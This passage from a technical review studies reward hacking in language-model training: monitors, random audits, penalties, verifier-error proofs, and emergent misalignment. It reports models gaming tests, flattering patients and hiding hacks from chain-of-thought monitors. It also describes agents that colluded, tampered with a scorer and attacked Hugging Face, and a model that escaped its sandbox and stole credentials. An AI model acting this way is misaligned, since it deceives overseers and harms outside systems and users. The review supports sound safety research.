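Developers cannot use these simulated monitors as a defense, since anyone who has the true labels has no reason to corrupt them. The closest practical equivalent is a random audit. An accurate audit of a random half of the responses misses a random half of the hacks and causes no false alarms, so $a - f$ is 0.5. A penalty of 3 points would be too small at that rate, but 6 points would be enough under the simple payoff calculation.

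Choosing a real monitor at random from a pool may help less, because outputs that fool one monitor may also fool the others. In three runs trained against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, which Wong and colleagues had not used in training, were 30% to 34% less accurate on the same policies.

### More reward for honest work

The payoff formula also suggests raising $h$ by training on easier problems. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 problems, which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without any monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, but only 60% of those on the easiest set did. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

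Average payoffs cannot fully explain this result. On every set, an unmonitored hack earned the full 3.5 points, more than the average honest attempt. The difference may come from how GRPO compares responses. If a hack is the only one of 16 responses to pass, its advantage is about +3.9. If seven correct solutions also pass, the hack's advantage falls to +1.0, and those solutions get the same advantage. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that when correct solutions are frequent, training has something other than hacks to reinforce.

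Easier problems did more than delay the hacking, since its rate hardly changed when the researchers doubled the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps. But a developer who wants a model to solve harder problems has to make the training set harder as the model improves.

### Penalizing or removing flagged responses

The developer can remove a flagged response from the update instead of penalizing it. A caught exploit then gets an advantage of zero rather than the negative advantage that a large enough penalty would give it. Exploits that escape get a positive advantage under either method. Removal produces no negative advantage to offset this, so an exploit that outscores the rest of its group whenever it escapes is still reinforced on average at any catch rate below 100%.

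Preliminary experiments in December 2025 compared removal with penalties in an earlier version of the same programming environment, with three runs per setting. Across all the monitors tested, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with removal and one with penalties. Removal did slightly less damage to honest learning. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with removal solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, probably because a false alarm discarded a good response instead of discouraging it.

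Removing many responses can also lead to more hacking. In one run, an increasingly inaccurate probe removed more than half of the responses. The few hacks it missed then strongly influenced the remaining update, and hacking spread within a few steps.

One penalty run failed even though its simulated monitor was 90% accurate. A hack averaged 0.8 points, less than the overall average for honest attempts but more than the 0.5 points for a failed attempt, so hacking was still the policy's best option on problems it could not solve. At this catch rate, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points for a hack to score less on average than a failed attempt that triggers no false alarm.

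The later experiments showed another weakness of removal. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack, but the policy still learned to hack in four of ten runs. They counted a response as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Some responses replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, so they stayed in training and earned full reward. The policy learned from these responses to replace the tests, and removing the hacks did nothing to discourage this.

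Wong and colleagues recommend removal when the monitor is a probe. Penalties led policies to change their internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores, and removal prevented this. However, removal did not prevent hacking, and it brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but increased the policy's incentive to adapt. When the researchers doubled the weight of a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing worthless answers that the probe did not flag.

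Their experiments with medical advice show why accuracy is a poor guide to a monitor's value. The policy earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, and it learned to flatter patients. A probe caught 18% of the flattering responses with 10% false alarms at a strict threshold, and 75% with 48% false alarms at a looser one. Its accuracy was about the same at both thresholds, 62% and 61%, but $a - f$ rose from 0.08 to 0.27. A standard penalty based on the probe did not reduce hacking. Combining the looser threshold with removal and easier questions cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The three changes were made together, so the reduction can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

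### What the verifier's verdicts leave open

Audits supply information that the verifier's verdicts do not contain. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee a certain kind of improvement without such information. They consider a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors. Because correct responses and accepted errors earn the same reward, training does not inherently favor the correct ones. In their simplest example, with one correct response and one accepted error, training favors whichever is already more common.

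A developer may want to adjust training so that accepted errors become rarer but correct responses do not. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment can guarantee this if the developer's only evidence of correctness is the training record, even a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts, model weights and gradients.

The proof divides the responses that the verifier accepts into two groups and compares two possible situations. In the first, group 1 is correct and group 2 is wrong. In the second, the reverse is true. The verifier accepts both groups either way, so the record is identical, and any method that relies on the record makes the same changes to the policy. To succeed in the first situation, the method must make group 2 rarer without making group 1 rarer. To succeed in the second, it must do the opposite, and no change to the policy can do both.

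Randomness doesn't help, because coin tosses contain no information about which group is correct. For any sequence of tosses, the policy again changes in the same way in both situations, so the method fails in at least one of them.

Randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts, adding noise to its scores or ignoring some of them at random therefore cannot provide a guarantee. By the same argument, neither can a KL penalty or gradient regularization. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues applied gradient regularization and evaluated the same policies under both sets of labels. At the strongest setting, it achieved the desired result less than a quarter of the time under one set and never under the other.

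The argument extends to any number of graders whose scores would be the same in both situations. Combining them can still help if the developer has a reason to believe, for example, that at least one grader will reject each exploit. That belief is information about correctness, and it rules out some of the possible situations. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not predict that a method will fail on any particular task. In the experiments described earlier, gradient regularization improved results because flat regions happened to coincide with accurate rewards.

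The unreliable exploit in Egashira and colleagues' experiment fits the theorem, because their verifier randomized its verdicts only for wrong answers, which required identifying those answers first.

### Turning audits into a correction

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct, which rules out every situation in which the response has the opposite label. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training update. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct response and $p_H$ the probability that it gives an accepted error. Ordinary training follows $g$, the gradient of $p_G + p_H$. The simplest correction subtracts $\lambda \nabla p_H$ from $g$, which on average is equivalent to deducting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every accepted error.

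The developer doesn't have to audit every response to estimate this correction. If each accepted response is audited with probability $\rho$, dividing the penalty for each error found by $\rho$ makes up, on average, for the errors that the audits miss. With $\lambda = 2$ and a quarter of accepted responses audited, each error found loses 8 points, and the average payoff of an exploit is −1, the same as if the developer audited everything with a 2-point penalty. The estimate becomes noisier as audits become rarer. Each error has a weight of $1/\rho$ if it is audited and 0 otherwise, and the variance of this weight is $(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is 3 when the developer audits 25% of responses and 99 at 1%.

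Random selection matters because every accepted response must have some chance of being audited. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed subset of the possible responses. When that subset was small, accepted errors remained common in a neural policy.

Subtracting $\lambda \nabla p_H$ can also make correct responses rarer, since both kinds depend on the same weights. The full method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate:

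$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g^\top \nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The correction $u$ leaves the growth of $p_G + p_H$ unchanged at the current policy, so any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors fall and correct responses rise whenever the correction outweighs the push toward errors from the verifier's rewards. The proof assumes exact gradients, audits that cover all the errors, and a verifier that never rejects correct work.

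They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a simple task, replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so copying the hint always passed. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in total and five seeds per setting. They computed the correction separately from the GRPO advantages, so the division by the standard deviation did not cancel it.

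| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Simple correction | Half | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Full correction | All | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Full correction | Half | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Full correction | A quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

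Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 audits per run and kept nearly all of the benefit. The full correction worked faster, reaching 85% correctness after five rounds when every accepted response was audited, compared with 66% for the simple correction. By the end, the simple correction did about as well or slightly better, so an ordinary penalty on audited errors was enough in this case.

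This task suited audits unusually well. The exploit made up more than a third of responses at the start, so even a few audits found many examples. If an exploit instead appeared in 1% of responses and the developer audited 1% of all responses, audits would catch it about once every 39 training steps, at 256 responses per step. The verifier would reward the exploit about 100 times for each catch.

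### Rare audits as a backstop

When audits are rare, penalties alone are an impractical deterrent. If audits cover 1% of responses, an uncaught exploit scores 1 and honest attempts average 0.35, a caught exploit would have to score below −64 for exploits to average less than honest attempts. Training on the trusted grader at regular intervals is also a weak deterrent when the intervals are long, which is why Egashira and colleagues needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

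Rare audits are more useful for discovering exploits. If an exploit appears in 1% of accepted responses, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The developer can then add a test for it to the verifier, which checks every later response and is less expensive to run than an audit.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has proposed a system built on this idea. A verifier checks each response for correctness and hacking, while the policy separately reports its own hacks and earns a reward for reporting accurately. If the two reports disagree, a more powerful second verifier investigates. In most cases both find nothing wrong, and the system usually accepts the response, but it sends a small random share of these responses to the second verifier to catch hacks that the first one missed and the policy did not report. An archive stores every confirmed hack, and the first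 verifier uses it to write new tests.

Millidge also recommends random checks because a policy might learn to recognize the tasks that developers plant to test its honesty. It could then report problems on those tasks and stay silent on the rest. If any task might lead to an audit, behaving well only on the planted ones is not enough.

The proposal is speculative and includes no experiments. It also depends on the second verifier, which could use more computing power, rerun the task and ask a person for help. If that verifier accepts the same exploit as the first, auditing more responses will not reveal it.

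## What noisy and hidden grading costs for safety

Most experiments with imperfect feedback report average scores. These scores can show some drawbacks, such as accuracy lost to flipped rewards, quality lost when too much of the rubric is missing, and good but unusual responses that an uncertainty penalty discourages. But they are of little use for detecting harmful behavior that is rare, that appears outside the training task, or that the model conceals.

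### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor always catches it but also flags 5% of harmless responses. Training then punishes about 500 harmless responses for each harmful one. Deliberate noise can cause the same problem with a much better monitor. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 100 harmless responses for each harmful one. If the developer reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, that number rises to about 590, while the chance of catching the harmful response falls only from 100% to 95%.

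Random false alarms make training updates much noisier, though they don't change which behavior training favors, because a harmful response still loses far more reward on average than a harmless one. In GRPO with groups of 16, 10,000 responses make up 625 groups. If one of those responses is harmful and the false alarm rate is 5%, about 350 groups contain at least one false alarm and only one contains the harmful response. If the responses in a group otherwise score alike, a single flagged response gets an advantage of about −3.9, whether or not the flag is correct.

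False alarms that follow a pattern do more lasting damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 responses discuss medicine doses, and all 500 false alarms fall on them. The policy would learn to avoid such answers long before it learned to avoid the harm. Egashira and colleagues' models similarly learned to avoid whatever made the verifier reject their outputs.

Developers can make harmful responses more common in training by using prompts designed to provoke them. If one in ten responses to these prompts is harmful, 10,000 responses include 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor wrongly flags only 450 of the other 9,000. This covers only the kinds of harm that the developer thought of. A second monitor could also recheck every flagged response. If its false alarms were as frequent as the first monitor's and independent of them, only 25 of the 500 false alarms that occur when harm is rare would remain.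 If the two monitors' false alarms were as correlated as the errors of the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, about 290 would remain.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and measuring the effect would require a large sample. A developer has to sample about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 harm at least once. For an 80% chance of detecting that noise had doubled the harm's rate, it would need roughly 235,000 responses from each model.

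### Errors in preference and safety labels

Safety data contains many problems before anyone adds noise to it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 92,840 pairs of responses from two public datasets, and kept only the 11.8% with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In one dataset, the preferred response was unsafe in 82% of pairs.

For many of those labels, the raters correctly marked the safer of two responses, but the safer response can still be unsafe. A policy trained on these labels may learn that mildly harmful answers are good. One prompt asked how to conceal a license plate to steal gas. The preferred response suggested a hiding place, and the rejected one offered no help.

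Real labeling errors also tend to follow a pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and argues that reward models memorize the resulting errors, which policies then exploit. Deliberate flips could cause similar problems if the developer applies them to preference data. In reinforcement learning, each flip affects one response once, but a flipped comparison stays in the dataset, where the reward model may see it many times.

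Safety judgments may hold up well under noisy grading. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the researchers corrupted the labels used to train reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The models' accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except completely random labels. The researchers suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal than others. Random errors did more damage than a systematic shift in the ratings, presumably because a shift can leave most of the ranking intact. With the shift, average accuracy across all categories was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise.

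Training a policy directly on noisy comparisons seems riskier. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in safety training. Results worsened markedly for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. The most robust method relied on an outside reward model that the flips had not affected. A developer who adds noise on purpose would also need a clean signal from elsewhere, and could train on that signal instead.

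Methods built to tolerate random errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested labels flipped at random and labels flipped according to response length, which created a bias toward short responses. When at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, a version of DPO designed for noisy data did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Exploits that survive a partial defense

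Most of the defenses described so far reduced hacking without ending it. Suppose a training run grades a million responses, 5% of them use an exploit, and the defense denies the reward to 90% of those. Training still rewards the exploit 5,000 times, and the policy may learn more than just the exploit from those rewards.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about a few exploits, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents, and then trained them on Anthropic's coding tasks. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, list sabotage and cooperation with malicious users among the results.

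Results from later experiments differ on how general this is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. Training on the invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so hacking was not the only cause.

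Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two large open models discover exploits in a wide range of coding tasks. Both learned to hack often, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Training made almost no difference on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of wider misbehavior.

Qi, Wright and colleagues found an intermediate result in Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never attacked without authorization. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward.

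Minor exploits can also lead to more serious ones, which matters for any defense that blocks the worst exploits but lets small ones through. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models were finetuned on examples of hacks that caused little harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure.

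None of these experiments was designed to compare exploits that always work with exploits that work only sometimes. Yudelson and Ivanov note that earlier studies generally used exploits that worked every time. Egashira and colleagues did make an exploit unreliable, but they measured arithmetic accuracy, not wider misbehavior. In their experiments, an exploit that worked half the time never became common, so there was little cheating for training to generalize from, but one that worked 80% of the time became more common for a while in one model. This suggests that a defense too weak to make an exploit unrewarding on average still leaves the policy with many rewarded examples of cheating. It is an inference that these examples would lead to wider misbehavior, as they do without a defense.

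A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considers a model that can gain from hacking in 10% of its training environments. The commenter attributes the trouble to failing to detect and punish attempts in the other 90%, or to the model learning which 10% are vulnerable. Random audits help with the second problem if they cover every environment.

There are also ways to limit the spread without catching every exploit. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that varied safety training and *inoculation prompting* both worked. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, so it does not learn to associate hacking with disobedience.

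### Agents that investigate their own grading

Hidden grading is meant to keep a policy from tailoring its behavior to the grader, but a capable agent can respond by trying to find out how the grading works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test did this on a large scale and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

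The test asked each agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many agents were given a flaw that could not be used that way, so their task was impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it.

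They thought this was not enough, because they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the fake flags would have passed. The agents instead spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, tamper with it, or make their transcripts look legitimate. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their most common reason was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it.

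The incident was not a test of randomized grading, because the scoring rule was fixed and no comparison group of agents knew the rule. The impossible tasks could also explain the behavior, since honest work could not succeed on them. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs had this problem. METR also did not investigate how the behavior arose in training. The incident does show that uncertainty about grading does not always make agents cautious, since their belief in a hidden check discouraged a simple form of cheating but led to a much more harmful one.

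The earlier example with two graders shows why an agent might try to find out which grader it will face. Knowing this raised the average reward from 0.7 to 0.85, a gain of 0.15 points per response. If 1,200 agents could share the information, they would gain 180 points in total, far more than the 0.7 that one agent would lose by sacrificing its own task.

There is better evidence that training makes models attend to their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The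 difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how much the model follows the grader over the other authority.

This difference grew during training, while comparisons between other authorities stayed close to zero. The same method showed that the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate comparison, training a gpt-oss-120b model to hack raised the difference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results measure sensitivity to beliefs about graders. It is again an inference that secrecy would make such a model investigate or act on a wrong guess.

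A developer can keep grading unpredictable with less secrecy by publishing the procedure and making the random draw only after the response is complete, so an agent can't discover the draw in advance. The agent could still gain by tampering with the draw or the grader, so both have to be out of its reach. A secret but fixed rule is weaker because one discovery exposes it for every later task.

Hiding the grader can also make safety tests less informative. Qi and colleagues' model looked aligned when no grader was apparent, so a test that concealed all signs of grading could have missed the model's misconduct. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment behind later cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added a test in which a misconfigured task has no permitted solution.

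### Penalties that make hacking harder to see

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text helps catch exploits. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, given only a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in the reasoning of a more advanced model during training.

Training can remove evidence of reward hacking from a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The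 share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, these unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

A change of this size could leave a monitor unable to deter hacking. Suppose a monitor catches every hack mentioned in the model's reasoning, misses all the others, and never raises a false alarm. Its catch rate would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%, just below the 65% needed to remove the incentive to hack in Wong and colleagues' programming task.

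Random noise would not have had this effect. A random flip does not depend on what the reasoning mentions, so it gives the policy no incentive to leave anything out. The penalty in Google's run was systematic, and a policy could avoid it by hacking without mentioning the hack in its reasoning. Other forms of imperfect feedback carry the same risk if any of their graders penalizes the reasoning. If a developer picks one of ten judges at random, and one of the ten marks down open discussion of shortcuts, a policy that leaves out that discussion still gets more reward on average.

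Google's report also contains evidence that developers can remedy this by grading only the final work and keeping the reasoning for monitoring. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A KL penalty can make a model's reasoning and general conduct look better while the model continues to exploit the grader. Golechha and colleagues found that the penalty made some models describe an honest attempt to solve the problem in their reasoning while they hacked. This may be because the penalty keeps the reasoning close to the starting model's, which contained little about exploits. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more in other ways, but they discussed the hacks openly in their reasoning.

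Deliberate noise at least leaves the developer's records intact. The training code can store each score before altering it, and a monitor can search the original scores and the model's reasoning for exploits without affecting the reward.
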